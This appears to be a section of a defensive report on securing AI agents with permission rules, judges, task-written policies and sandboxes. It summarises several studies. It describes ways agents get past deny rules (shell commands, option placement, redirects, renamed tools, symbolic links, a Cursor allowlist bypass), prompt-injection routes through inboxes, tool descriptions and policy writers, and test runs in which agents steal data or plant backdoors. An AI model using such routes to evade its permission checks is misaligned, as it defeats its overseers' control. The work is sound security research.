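Claude Code also has a tool that fetches web pages, and Anthropic gives `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` as the form of a rule for it. To apply such a rule, the harness takes the host name, which is the part of the address before the first slash, and compares it with the entry. *How to Configure Claude Code Permissions*, a guide from the company Fast.io, explains that a plain entry matches one exact host. An entry that starts with an asterisk and a dot matches any subdomain, but not the main domain. This guide is unofficial, so a developer should test the behaviour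 before relying on it. By its account, two entries would give these results:

| Web address | `docs.example.com` | `*.example.com` |
|---|---|---|
| `docs.example.com/install` | Match | Match |
| `docs.example.com/uploads/visitor-file` | Match | Match |
| `blog.example.com/news` | No match | Match |
| `example.com/install` | No match | No match |
| `docs.example.com.example.net/install` | No match | No match |

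The last address belongs to whoever owns `example.net`, because the end of a host name determines its owner. A cruder check that searched for the approved name anywhere in the address would accept it. The second address matches because the rule does not check anything after the slash, so it allows a visitor's upload along with the official pages.

The rule also covers only the fetching tool. Anthropic points out that an agent that can run shell commands can still download pages with another program. A command pattern meant to limit that program to one website is fragile, because the agent can put an option before the address or use a link that redirects elsewhere. Anthropic suggests denying download programs in the shell, listing approved domains for the fetching tool, and adding a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files and network an agent's commands can reach.

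#### A tool server rule

For tools from outside suppliers, an entry combines the server's name with the tool's. In an example from the Fast.io guide, one rule allows every tool on a server called "workspace" and another denies that server's tool for deleting a workspace. This works only if deletion is a separate tool. If one tool reads, edits and deletes, a rule on its name allows or blocks all three.

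### Where fixed lists do well

Matching text takes almost no time. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026) compared rule-based guards with an LLM judge on 216 recorded runs of coding agents. Two rule-based guards finished in under three seconds with no fees. The full evaluation of four guards took about 55 minutes, mostly because of calls to the judge, which cost about $0.30 per 1,000 steps.

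When a rule blocks a call, a developer can find the entry responsible and correct it. Teams can store Claude Code's rules with their source code, so colleagues can review edits to the list like any other code change. A developer can inspect a classifier's prompt or training data but cannot use them to predict every verdict.

Planted text can't create an exception to a fixed list. Claude Code enforces its rules outside the model, so text that convinces the agent to attempt a forbidden call doesn't change whether a deny rule matches the call. Zhou and colleagues used text to prolong checks by LLM judges, but text can't prolong a check against a fixed list in this way. An attacker can still persuade the agent to misuse an action that the list permits, so the safety of an allow list depends on the most harmful thing an agent could do with the actions on it.

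Block lists are also useful against accidents. An agent that runs a harmful command by mistake usually writes it in its ordinary form, which a pattern can match. UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* include the instructor's own Claude Code settings, which allow every shell command except those that match about 20 patterns for common disasters, such as wiping a disk. The instructor also keeps copies of important work elsewhere and reviews the agent's changes, and advises students not to start with such loose settings.

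### Why a block list is never complete

To stop a harmful effect, a block list has to contain every action that could cause it. In an example from the UT Austin slides, a rule can stop Claude Code's file-reading tool from opening the folder with the user's login keys, but a shell command can still print the files in it. Similarly, a rule against the usual deletion command doesn't stop a script that deletes files. Anthropic says a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and is not a security boundary around the program.

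More careful matching can close some of the gaps. Claude Code, for example, looks for denied commands inside loops and nested commands. Yang's AgentTrust rewrites disguised commands in a standard form before it compares them with its rules. In Yang's tests of the first version, this step halved the miss rate for disguised attacks.

Adding entries can never complete a block list, because an agent that can write programs can produce the same effect with endlessly many different texts. Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, also rules out a checker that correctly decides, for every possible program, whether it will do something such as delete a file. A checker can still be safe if it rejects every program it can't analyse, but then it works like an allow list.

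Each new program on a computer adds more ways to produce the same effects. An agent may find one without an attacker's help. For example, the agent tested by Ji and colleagues edited files because a command-line tool was missing. A block list written for that tool would not have covered those edits.

A sandbox avoids much of this problem because it checks what a command does instead of how it is written. The operating system blocks any program from writing outside the permitted folders. But the sandbox's own settings are still lists, usually of folders and domains, so they have the weaknesses of an allow list.

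### What an allow list approves

An allow list can stop attacks that nobody has anticipated, because it blocks anything not listed. Its main weakness is that it permits things by name, while the harm depends on what they do when the agent uses them.

#### Interpreters and other programs that run programs

Python is an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. A rule that allows every Python command therefore lets the agent delete files, send data and start other programs through Python.

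Such rules are common. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a shell allow rule by hand. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent had rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. Anthropic doesn't specify whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone with a rule had in effect allowed any command; otherwise, about 24 per cent of active users had done so. The practice was spreading by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

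Anthropic published the figures to argue for auto mode, which suspends these broad rules, so it had a reason to emphasise the weakness of handwritten lists. Its claim of equivalence is right for an attacker, who needs only one route, but less accurate for accidents. A user who allows only Python will still be asked for approval if the agent tries to delete a folder with an ordinary shell command.

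Runners share this property with interpreters. Developers often use them to start another command inside a prepared environment. A rule that allows everything after the runner's name also allows any command the agent puts there. Anthropic recommends a separate rule for each combination of runner and command.

Claude Code handles some of these cases itself. Even when a rule allows every use of the search program `find`, Claude Code does not automatically approve its options for deleting files or running other commands. These built-in exceptions are in effect a small block list inside the allow list, and Anthropic has had to keep extending it. For example, Claude Code normally lets the agent list running programs without approval, but asks for approval if an option would also print their environment variables, which often contain passwords. Versions before 2.1.290 do not recognise one way of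 writing that option.

Cursor, another coding agent, had a more serious gap. According to the CVE Program's official record of CVE-2026-22708, *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026), versions before 2.3 could run some shell commands that were not on the allowlist without approval, which let a prompt injection change settings that influence trusted commands.

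#### Installers, files and websites

An approved installer can fetch different code tomorrow than it did today. When Claude Code's auto mode appeared, its default exceptions let the agent install packages that a project already listed. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, objected that this would not protect a project from a compromised package if the project's list did not specify an exact version. He cited an attack involving the LiteLLM package on the morning of 24 March 2026, the same day he was writing. The exception was a line in the classifier's instructions, but a fixed rule allowing the same command would have had the same weakness.

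A project can pin a package, which means naming the exact version to install. The project then won't automatically install later releases, whether they are malicious or contain security fixes.

File names can mislead in a similar way. A symbolic link is an entry in one folder that points to a file somewhere else. In an example from the UT Austin slides, a path appears to lie in an approved project folder but leads to payroll records outside it. A guard has to follow the link and check the file's actual location.

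One approved domain may cover many people's content. An online shop might let its agent upload product pictures to a storage service that thousands of other companies use. In Yang's example, an attacker gets the agent to send stolen data to the attacker's own space on such a service. A domain rule allows the upload because the service is on the list.

Code-hosting sites have both private and public projects, so the same command can send code to colleagues or publish it. A command pattern doesn't show whether the project is public. Even a rule that names the exact project gives the wrong answer if somebody later makes that project public. Anthropic says that auto mode now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before it allows such a command.

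### Which threats rules can decide

Fixed rules work best on threats that Yang calls lexical, such as a private key pasted into code or a setting that makes stored files public. Harmless actions rarely contain the same text, so a rule can catch these threats with few false alarms. A semantic threat looks like a harmless action, so a rule either blocks both or allows both.

When Yang added rules for cloud systems and tested them on 189 new actions, the effect varied with the kind of action:

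| Kind of action | Accuracy, original rules | Accuracy, with added rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud accounts and secrets | 40% | 70% |
| Network transfers | 52% | 65% |
| Automated building and deployment | 36% | 48% |
| Files and settings | 50% | 58% |
| Shell commands and lasting access | 73% | 77% |
| Monitoring | 59% | 59% |
| Software packages | 50% | 50% |
| Databases | 29% | 29% |

The largest gain was for cloud accounts, where many dangerous commands have a recognisable form. Accuracy did not change in the last three categories, where the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored between 78 and 86 per cent. Each category had about 24 actions on average, so a four-point difference may come from a single action, but the gain for cloud accounts is too large to come from one action.

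An engineer fixing a fault and an intruder may read the same stored password with exactly the same command. As with Ray's matched pairs, an LLM judge that receives only the command can't tell the two apart any better than a rule can.

#### Text patterns against a judge in StepShield

The pattern guard in *StepShield* had 847 text patterns, which Felicia and colleagues took from OWASP, the attack-technique catalogue MITRE ATT&CK and the code scanner Semgrep. Another rule-based guard enforced 23 kinds of constraint, such as a ban on network connections to unlisted domains. A third guard used GPT-4.1-mini as a judge to assess each step together with up to five earlier ones. A fourth checked steps against the patterns first and sent uncertain ones to the judge.

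Half of the 216 runs were "rogue", meaning the agent did something harmful outside its task, such as stealing data or creating a hidden way back into the system. In the other half, agents completed the same kinds of task properly. One flagged step was enough to flag a run.

| Guard | Rogue runs flagged, of 108 | Clean runs flagged, of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 93 (86.1%) | 84 (77.8%) |
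| 23 kinds of constraint | 26 (24.1%) | 27 (25.0%) |
| LLM judge | 103 (95.4%) | 6 (5.6%) |
| Patterns, then judge | 82 (75.9%) | 48 (44.4%) |

The patterns caught most rogue runs mainly because they flagged most runs. If one run in twelve were rogue, about 91 per cent of the patterns' alarms would be false, compared with 40 per cent of the judge's. The constraints did no better than chance, and they missed every case in which an agent gave itself extra permissions or took over computing resources, because their list did not cover those actions.

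Runs in the collection averaged about 13 steps, so if false alarms were independent, flagging 11 per cent of harmless steps would mean flagging 78 per cent of clean runs.

Even in rogue runs, the patterns raised their first alarm on average five steps before the agent did anything wrong. The first alarm came at the harmful step or within the next three in only 23 per cent of the runs the patterns caught, about the same as for alarms at random times. For the judge, the figure was 89 per cent. However, the test recorded only the first alarm in each run, so it does not show whether the patterns would also have matched a later harmful step. This matters for a guard that blocks one call and lets the agent continue, because it would check that step too.

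The size of the judge's advantage is also uncertain. On the larger set of runs used for development, the order reversed, with the patterns flagging 18.6 per cent of clean runs and the judge 36.4 per cent. Felicia and colleagues explain that the clean runs in that set came from the same templates they had used to develop the patterns. This accounts for the patterns' good result, but it is less clear why the judge did so much worse. Language models wrote all the runs, which are tidier than real records.

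Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern-based guards in general are unsuitable for monitoring agents in real time, but their results support this only for a large, general collection of patterns. They did not test a short list like the instructor's, which covers only unmistakable disasters. Such a list would probably catch far fewer rogue runs but also disturb far fewer clean ones.

### How entries become outdated

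#### New attacks and new ways of working

The same two studies best measure how rules perform on unfamiliar material. The *StepShield* patterns flagged about four times the share of clean runs when the runs came from new templates. Yang's original rules missed 6.1 per cent of dangerous actions in a collection similar to the one they were written for, and 52.9 per cent in the new collection. Their false positive rate rose from 2.1 to 22.4 per cent. Out-of-date rules can therefore miss more dangerous actions and also raise more false alarms.

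Neither study followed a list over months of use, so these figures do not show how quickly a list gets worse. Yang's new collection also had a high proportion of semantic attacks, which his rules would have handled badly even when new.

Yang uses an LLM judge for cases that no rule decides, then turns suitable verdicts into new rules to keep up with new lexical attacks. In a simulation that replayed recorded verdicts, the share of actions that needed the judge fell from 50 to 44 per cent. The drop was small because semantic attacks have no fixed text that a rule could match.

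#### New and renamed tools

When a supplier adds a tool, an allow list of individual names blocks it or requires approval for it, while a block list lets it through. A wildcard makes an allow list behave more like a block list. In the workspace server example, the rule that allows all the server's tools also covers any the supplier adds next year.

Renaming a tool can undo a prohibition. Suppose the supplier renames the deletion tool from `delete_workspace` to `remove_workspace`. The deny rule no longer matches anything, and the wildcard now approves the deletion. Claude Code warns the user at startup about a deny rule that matches no known tool, but Anthropic exempts names that contain an underscore. The names of all tools on outside servers contain underscores, so the user would get no warning.

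Claude Code can match a rule against the model that the agent requests for a sub-agent, but it compares the exact text, so a rule for the short name `opus` does not match a request that uses the model's full name.

#### Changed descriptions and domains

A supplier can also keep a tool's name but change its description, which the agent reads as instructions for using the tool. A rule that lists only the name still allows the tool. Liu and colleagues' attacks showed how much harm a hostile description can do, but their descriptions were hostile from the start, so the experiment does not measure how often suppliers change approved tools.

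A harness can detect any change to an approved description by storing the description's cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from the text and changes if even one character does. If the hash differs later, the harness can ask the user to approve the description again. The user will then also have to approve every spelling correction, and may soon approve changes without reading them.

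A domain can change owners without changing its name. If a small software project stops paying for its domain, a stranger can register it and publish new instructions there, and an agent with the domain on its allow list will still fetch them. If the project instead moves its documentation to a new address, the list blocks the real documentation until somebody adds that address.

### Keeping a list up to date

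Organisations that control which programs may run on their computers have long had the same problem. *Application Whitelisting Trifold*, an archived factsheet from the US National Security Agency, says that allow lists have the advantage of not needing daily updates, unlike a virus scanner's signatures, but the disadvantage of needing regular maintenance.

NIST's *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) explains why the amount of maintenance a list needs depends on what its entries record. The guide does not discuss agents, so the last column of this table adds the nearest equivalent for them.

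| What the entry records | What can go wrong | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| File name | A malicious file can use the same name | Tool name |
| Folder | Anything placed in the folder can run | Whole tool server or domain |
| Publisher | Old versions with known flaws can still run | Any tool from a trusted supplier |
| Hash of the file | Every update needs a new entry | Hash of a tool's description or code |

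Precise entries need frequent updates, but entries broad enough to need few updates allow more than the owner intended. Sedgewick and colleagues generally prefer to identify software by both publisher and hash, but warn that this can take a lot of work to maintain. Legitimate software stops working if nobody adds the hashes of new versions, and programs with known flaws can keep running if nobody removes the old ones.

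Many products reduce the work of maintaining an allow list by letting an administrator name trusted updaters, whose changes go onto the list automatically. This avoids delays in installing security fixes, but it also lets an attacker who controls an updater add malicious software to the list. An agent's package installer has a similar role, and the LiteLLM case shows the danger of trusting whatever it fetches.

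Sedgewick and colleagues strongly recommend testing a list in audit mode first, where the software records what the list would have blocked but lets it run. For an agent, this record would show which legitimate calls are missing from an allow list before the list interrupts anyone's work. It would not show which entries are too broad, because a harmful call that matches an entry looks like any other permitted call.

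The guide also advises organisations to assign dedicated staff to the list. According to the guide, the method is most practical on centrally managed computers that run a consistent set of programs. An agent that processes refunds with five tools fits that description fairly well, but a coding agent that installs new packages and writes new scripts every day does not. Many users allow every Python command, and they have in effect stopped maintaining a list for that agent.

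## What fixed rules cost in useful work, and rules written for each task

Even a well-maintained list can stop useful work, because the same action may be right for one request and wrong for the next. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, illustrate this with an agent that can send money. If the user asks it to "refund the person who sent me money last week", it needs the payment tool. If the user asks for a summary of the inbox, any payment is a theft or a mistake. A fixed rule that permits payments would let an attacker steal money through an injection in the inbox during the summary, while a rule that forbids them would prevent the refund.

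A rule can also hold each payment for approval, which leaves the decision to a user who may approve by habit. Or it can restrict the payment's details, but *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a rule can still block legitimate payments and permit harmful ones. The paper examines a payment rule from CaMeL, an earlier defence. Among other things, the rule requires that the recipient come from the user. When a user asks the agent to pay a bill, the recipient's details may appear only on the bill, so the rule blocks a legitimate payment. When a user asks the agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet, the agent may look up the price online, where planted text can inflate it. The rule permits the inflated payment because Joe is the right recipient.

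The dilemma is much weaker for an agent with one job. The online shop could write a fixed rule that refunds go only to the account on the order and never exceed the amount paid. Tiffany and colleagues accept that fixed policies suit such agents. Their argument is about general assistants that may get any request. They did not test one fixed policy across all tasks, so their experiments do not measure how much work such a policy would block.

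### Rules for combinations of tools

Fixed rules block more when they also cover combinations of tools. A tool that reads files and a tool that sends web requests may each be acceptable, but together they can send a confidential document to a stranger. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that gives every tool a policy recording, for example, how sensitive its data can be and whether it can send data outside the organisation. When a session starts, the system combines the policies of all the requested tools, keeping the strictest value of each setting, so adding a tool can tighten the rules but never loosen them.

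They tried this on 32 tools governed by 16 policies. By default, every tool in a session must be cleared for the most sensitive data that any of them handles. This ruled out 79.2 per cent of the possible pairs of policies and 95.5 per cent of the triples. A looser mode drops this requirement but still keeps confidential data away from tools that can send it outside. It ruled out 42.5 per cent of pairs and 60.5 per cent of triples.

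These figures count combinations rather than tasks, and users may rarely need many of the blocked combinations. But some are ordinary. For example, if the shop classed its order records as confidential, neither mode would let one agent read an order and then email the customer about it.

### Rules that remember the session

Schneider and colleagues' check at the start of a session depends on the tools' labels, so it blocks a combination of tools even if the agent would have sent nothing confidential. A guard can be more precise if it records what the agent has read. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that does this for several agents at once. When an agent looks up a contact, the guard stores the phone number and its source outside the agent. If the number later appears in a draft email, the guard can recognise it and block the email, even if a different agent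 wrote the draft.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 200 invented cases, 153 attacks and 47 harmless actions. They also ran a rival system, AgentSpec, twice with the same rules, first giving it only the proposed action and then adding the earlier actions of the session.

| Guard | Attacks blocked, of 153 | Harmless actions blocked, of 47 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, current action only | 26 (17.0%) | 0 |
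| AgentSpec, whole session | 145 (94.8%) | 11 (23.4%) |
| Llama Guard, current action only | 62 (40.5%) | 7 (14.9%) |
| Llama Guard, with earlier text | 30 (19.6%) | 2 (4.3%) |
| OpenAgentFlow | 147 (96.1%) | 3 (6.4%) |

Since AgentSpec's rules did not change, the rise from 17.0 to 94.8 per cent is due to the session history. Many of the attacks move private data from one tool to another, and the last action alone does not show where the data came from. History did not help Llama Guard, which received it as plain text and had to infer which value came from where.

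The evidence that memory helps is stronger than the evidence on how many false blocks it adds. The test had only 47 harmless cases, so AgentSpec's true rate of false blocks could be anywhere from about 14 to 37 per cent. OpenAgentFlow's advantage nearly disappeared in another set of 300 cases by the same researchers, where it wrongly blocked 7.8 per cent of harmless actions and AgentSpec with history wrongly blocked 8.6 per cent.

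The false-block figures also leave out work that employees request but the policy forbids. Chen and colleagues label actions according to the configured policy, which forbids, for example, copying a contact's phone number into a calendar note. If an employee asks for that, the test still counts blocking it as a success, because the guard ignores any permission that isn't in the policy.

AgentSpec did much worse on 1,220 recorded AgentDojo actions that another research group had labelled. Even with the session history, it caught 59.7 per cent of unsafe actions and stopped 10.9 per cent of safe ones. OpenAgentFlow caught 96.6 per cent and stopped 2.0 per cent, but it used language models as well as rules and sent 41 per cent of the actions to a large model for a final decision. When the same large model judged every action, it caught 98.6 per cent of unsafe ones but stopped 11.4 per cent of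 safe ones.

### A policy for one request

A policy written after the user makes a request can treat the refund and the inbox summary differently. Writing each one by hand would take longer than many of the tasks, so several research systems have a language model write the policies.

Sapien, which Tiffany and colleagues built mainly at Google, writes a policy for each task before the agent starts work. The model that writes the policy receives the user's request and the documentation for the available tools, but no emails, web pages or other outside text. It drafts a policy, checks the draft against a list of common faults and writes a final version.

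For the refund, the policy requires the agent to list past transactions before it pays anyone. The recipient and the amount must match a transaction from the past week. Neither value is available when the model writes the policy, so the policy refers to the result of a call the agent will make later.

An ordinary program enforces the policy by tracking which steps the agent has completed and storing the results that later conditions depend on. When the agent proposes a payment, the program compares it with the stored transactions, which takes less than a millisecond. If the payment doesn't match, the program blocks it and reports the failed condition to the agent. An injection in a transaction's description might lead the agent to try to pay somebody else, but it cannot change the condition.

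Some conditions need judgment, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The policy can ask an LLM judge a yes-or-no question about these, giving it only the texts to compare. Planted text may make the judge approve a false summary, but the program still checks the recipient separately.

The policy can expand during a task only where the user has delegated part of the request to an outside source. If the user asks the agent to do the tasks on a to-do page, nobody can know which tools it will need until the page has been read. The initial policy therefore permits the agent to fetch that page and leaves a gap for the rules covering those tasks. After the fetch, the model writes a second policy from the page's contents, and the program inserts it into the gap.

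#### What Sapien blocked, and what it cost

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with two Google models and two Anthropic models. On AgentDojo's 97 tasks, each model completed one to five fewer tasks with Sapien than without it. On 20 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with more than 600 tools, the four models together completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it.

To test security, the researchers assumed an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy permitted any series of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This is a harder test than the usual attack success rate, which the model's own resistance also lowers. For comparison, they had a model write a simple allow list of tool names for each task.

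| Policy written for each task | AgentDojo attacks blocked, of 949 | Toolathlon attacks blocked, of 212 |
|---|---|---|
| List of tool names | 82.7–86.8% | 32.4% |
| Sapien | 93.2–95.2% | 64.6% |

The list of tool names does well on AgentDojo because many of the attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. It is much weaker against the attacks that Tiffany and colleagues wrote for Toolathlon, which misuse the tools each task needs. Most of the attacks that Sapien still permitted depend on what a text means, such as a false statement in a report that the user asked for.

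A simple list of allowed tools can also block more useful work than a detailed policy. In one AgentDojo task, the agent had to carry out an emailed to-do list, which required sending a reply. The model that wrote the list of allowed tools left out the email tool because it seemed too dangerous, so the task failed. Sapien's more detailed policy let the agent email only the person who sent the to-do list.

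Detailed policies can still contain mistakes. One was written for a booking at "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". On AgentDojo, Sapien blocked 54 calls in 388 runs, and the agent made a permitted call after only 17 of them. Sapien also adds considerable delay. AgentDojo tasks took an average of 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, and 12 to 62 seconds without a policy. On Toolathlon's longer tasks, the average rose from 548 to 679 seconds.

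### Policies that can and cannot change

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens if a policy for one task cannot change after the task starts. In DRIFT, a model reads the user's request and lists the tools the agent should call, in order, with conditions for each argument. With a fixed plan, the agent may not depart from this list.

DRIFT's full design handles departures according to the kind of tool. It lets the agent make any call that only reads data. If a call changes data or affects somebody else, a judge compares the agent's calls so far with the user's request, and DRIFT adds the call to the plan if the judge approves. Otherwise it asks the user, although the experiments counted every such question as a refusal. A further component removes instructions that conflict with the request from tool results. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, the results on AgentDojo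 were:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan that can change | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| Plan that can change, with planted instructions removed | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |

The fixed plan stopped nearly all attacks, but the agent could no longer complete about a third of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Letting the plan change recovered three quarters of that loss, but the attack success rate rose by about three percentage points.

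On tasks of one or two steps, success followed a similar trend with the fixed plan and the plan that could change. On tasks of three or more steps, success fell sharply with the fixed plan but remained stable with the other. A fixed plan has to predict every call correctly, so each extra step adds another chance for a wrong prediction to stop the task.

Li and colleagues conclude that agents need policies that can change. This is probably right for long tasks, but AgentDojo is a poor test of it. According to Xiang and colleagues, only six of its 97 tasks require a change of plan or policy, too few to explain a loss of 20 percentage points. Most of the loss probably came from plans that were wrong or too narrow from the start, and a better planner could avoid those errors. Sapien's much smaller losses fit this explanation, since it used newer models and its policies can permit several ways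 to reach the same result.

The averages also understate how many tasks the agent still loses with DRIFT, because they give AgentDojo's four environments equal weight. Without an attack, all of the full system's losses were in the office environment, which has the most tasks. Across all 97 tasks, the agent completed 66 without a defence and 56 with DRIFT, a loss of about ten percentage points instead of the six shown by the averages.

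#### Progent, DRIFT and Sapien

Progent, another such system, can also have a language model write its rules from the user's request. The three systems differ most in what can cause the policy to change.

| | Progent | DRIFT | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the policy restricts | Individual tool calls and their arguments | The order of calls, their arguments and where values come from | Permitted sequences of calls, with conditions written as code |
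| When the policy can change | After any tool call | When the agent departs from the plan | Where the user has delegated part of the request |
| What the model reads before a change | Tool results | The user's request and the agent's calls | The source that the user named |

Li and colleagues compared Progent with DRIFT on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, the two performed similarly. Attacks succeeded 2.2 per cent of the time with Progent and 1.7 per cent with DRIFT, while Progent completed more tasks when there was no attack (76.3 against 71.6 per cent). With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 9.4 per cent of the time with Progent and 1.4 per cent with DRIFT. Li and colleagues suggest that a weak model has trouble deciding when and how to change the rules, an open-ended task that Progent requires. With DRIFT, the model answers simpler questions, such as whether a tool only reads data.

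Sapien's results are not comparable with these, because Tiffany and colleagues used newer models and assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent.

### Errors and attacks on the policy writer

All three systems use one language model to restrict another, so a bad policy can undo the protection. Some bad policies are simply mistakes. Needlessly loose policies accounted for 1.8 per cent of the AgentDojo attacks that Sapien permitted and 16 per cent of those on Toolathlon. In many of the Toolathlon cases, the policy let the agent write anywhere in a folder instead of only to the exact file, so an attacker could alter other files there.

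Vague requests are a harder problem. If two people called Bob have written to the user, "reply to Bob" permits a reply to either, and one may be an attacker. Xiang and colleagues argue that even a perfect model could not resolve this kind of ambiguity without asking the user.

The more serious objection is that an attacker could steer the model that writes the rules. Sapien avoids most of this risk at the start of a task because the model reads no outside text except the tools' documentation. But this protection depends on the documentation being trustworthy, and the hostile tool descriptions that Liu and colleagues tested show how an outside supplier could undermine it.

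A fixed policy blocks too much useful work, but updating it in response to what the agent finds gives an attacker a way to influence the rules. Xiang and colleagues criticise Progent for passing unrestricted tool results to the model that updates its rules. An injection in those results could mislead the agent into attempting a harmful call and also cause the model to change the rules to permit it.

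Tiffany and colleagues reply that Sapien consults an outside source only when the user has asked the agent to follow it. Somebody who can edit the user's to-do list can add a harmful task without tricking any model, but a user who delegates a list of chores probably does not mean to authorise every payment that appears on it. Sapien would need a separate confirmation step for such payments, which Tiffany and colleagues suggest for high-stakes actions. Their security test accounted for this danger by assuming that a policy written from an attacker's text would permit everything.

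Xiang and colleagues propose showing the judge only a short, structured description of each proposed change. If a web service has moved, the description would include which address the agent proposes to replace and why, but not the text of the page that announced the move. This would give an attacker much less room to influence the judge. But Ray's limit applies here too, because a judge with less text also has less evidence that the new address is genuine. Xiang and colleagues support the design with arguments and examples but no experiments, and they claim only that it would make simple attacks unlikely to succeed.

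DRIFT already works partly this way, since its judge reads the user's request and the agent's calls but no tool results. Two kinds of adaptive attack tried by Li and colleagues raised the success rate only from 1.4 to about 2 per cent. However, both attacks targeted the component that removes planted instructions, which Li and colleagues considered the only possible target. Xiang and colleagues disagree, because an attacker who influences the agent's calls also influences what the judge reads. The tests were also fairly mild, since one used attacks written by hand and the other used an automated method that typically needs about 20 queries, while Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800.

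DRIFT's exception for read-only calls leaves another gap, because fetching a web page sends the requested address to the site's owner, and that address can contain private data. Sapien also often leaves reading unrestricted, which accounted for 16 per cent of the AgentDojo attacks it permitted.

A developer can limit the damage from a bad policy by keeping a few fixed rules that no task policy may override. For example, a cap on the size of each refund would limit the loss from a fraudulent payment, whatever policy the model had written for that request.

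### Lists of request types

A company can also keep one policy for all users but describe permitted requests by their meaning, so that the policy covers wordings nobody has listed. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which Uber uses for customer-facing agents. Its allow list contains types of request the agent should handle. Its block list contains known kinds of attack and, if the company wishes, harmless requests outside the agent's job, such as asking a ride-booking assistant for medical advice.

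A language model drafts the allow list from the agent's code and product requirements. The system then observes real traffic without blocking anything, and legitimate types of request that the draft missed go onto the list. Later errors and new attacks lead to further revisions, which help keep the list current. These revisions need care because customers supply the traffic, and some may want a broader list.

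Another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, applies the lists to each customer message and to the agent's final answer. Uber wanted responses in under 100 milliseconds, and the model's median response time was 95. In a test with one production agent, it approved 99 to 100 per cent of harmless requests but also 15 per cent of general attacks. A model that took 150 milliseconds approved only 7 per cent of the attacks.

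Pal and colleagues also built a benchmark of 2,180 messages for four imagined agents, which handle office work, Slack, banking and travel. The table shows how well the model did with different instructions.

| Instructions to the model | Out-of-scope messages caught | Attacks and out-of-scope messages approved |
|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 57.3% | 25.0% |
| Allow list | 83.3% | 9.9% |
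| Revised allow list | 93.5% | 4.7% |
| Block list only | 14.5% | 49.0% |

The block list caught 87.2 per cent of attacks but few out-of-scope requests, because nobody can list everything an agent should not do. Adding it to the revised allow list raised the share of harmless messages blocked from 3.6 to 8.2 per cent and lowered overall accuracy from 95.9 to 94.9 per cent. This weakens the system's rationale for combining the two lists, which is that an allow list alone would block too many legitimate requests.

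The benchmark favours the allow list because Pal and colleagues based the benchmark's labels on the same list the model applied. They also revised the list after studying its errors, although they report a further check on held-out messages. All the figures come from Uber's researchers, who also report very low rates of both kinds of error in production.

The system has a narrower scope than Sapien. It checks customers' requests and the agent's answers, but not the tool calls in between, and the researchers did not test it against injections in outside content. "Refund my order" is a permitted type of request for a shop's agent whether or not the customer is owed a refund. The lists only limit which types of request the agent handles, so another check has to decide whether each payment is right.

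### Sandboxes

A sandbox restricts the files and network that an agent's programs can reach. If a prompt injection causes a coding agent to try to delete every file it can find, the agent can delete only the files inside the sandbox. The sandbox limits the damage without judging what the user wanted, so the attacker can't get around it by manipulating such a judgment.

The developer can also make it easy to undo mistakes inside the sandbox, for example by giving the agent a copy of a project. The agent can then install packages and run tests without asking for approval, and the user reviews the result before copying it back. This avoids much of the useful work lost to fixed rules for individual commands, because the agent can use any command that stays within the sandbox's limits.

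When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, Willison wrote that he still wanted coding agents to run in a sandbox by default, with fixed limits on files and network connections. He trusts such limits more than a language model's judgment, which can vary from one check to the next. In its account of how it built auto mode, Anthropic objects that somebody has to reconfigure a sandbox whenever the agent needs a new capability, and that access to the network or the rest of the computer weakens the isolation.

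Anthropic's objection is more about effort than safety. As with an allow list, the effort depends on how often the agent's work changes. A programmer who connects new services every week may come to find the settings a nuisance, which tempts people to loosen the sandbox's restrictions too much.

Willison's example of a malicious package supports using the sandbox, because the permission classifier may never see the package's code. Inside the sandbox, without network access or login keys, that code could damage the project but not send its contents elsewhere.

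A sandbox helps much less with actions that are meant to have effects outside it. The shop's agent needs access to the payment system to make any refund, and limits on files and network addresses that allow a refund also allow a theft through that system. Xiang and colleagues leave sandboxing out of their discussion because they focus on problems it cannot solve, including this one. Sandboxing can still be combined with other checks. A coding agent can do most of its work in a sandbox and submit only the actions that must leave it, such as publishing code, to a classifier or a policy written for the task. The classifier then has fewer actions to check, and the developer does not have to open the sandbox for every action that needs to reach the outside world.
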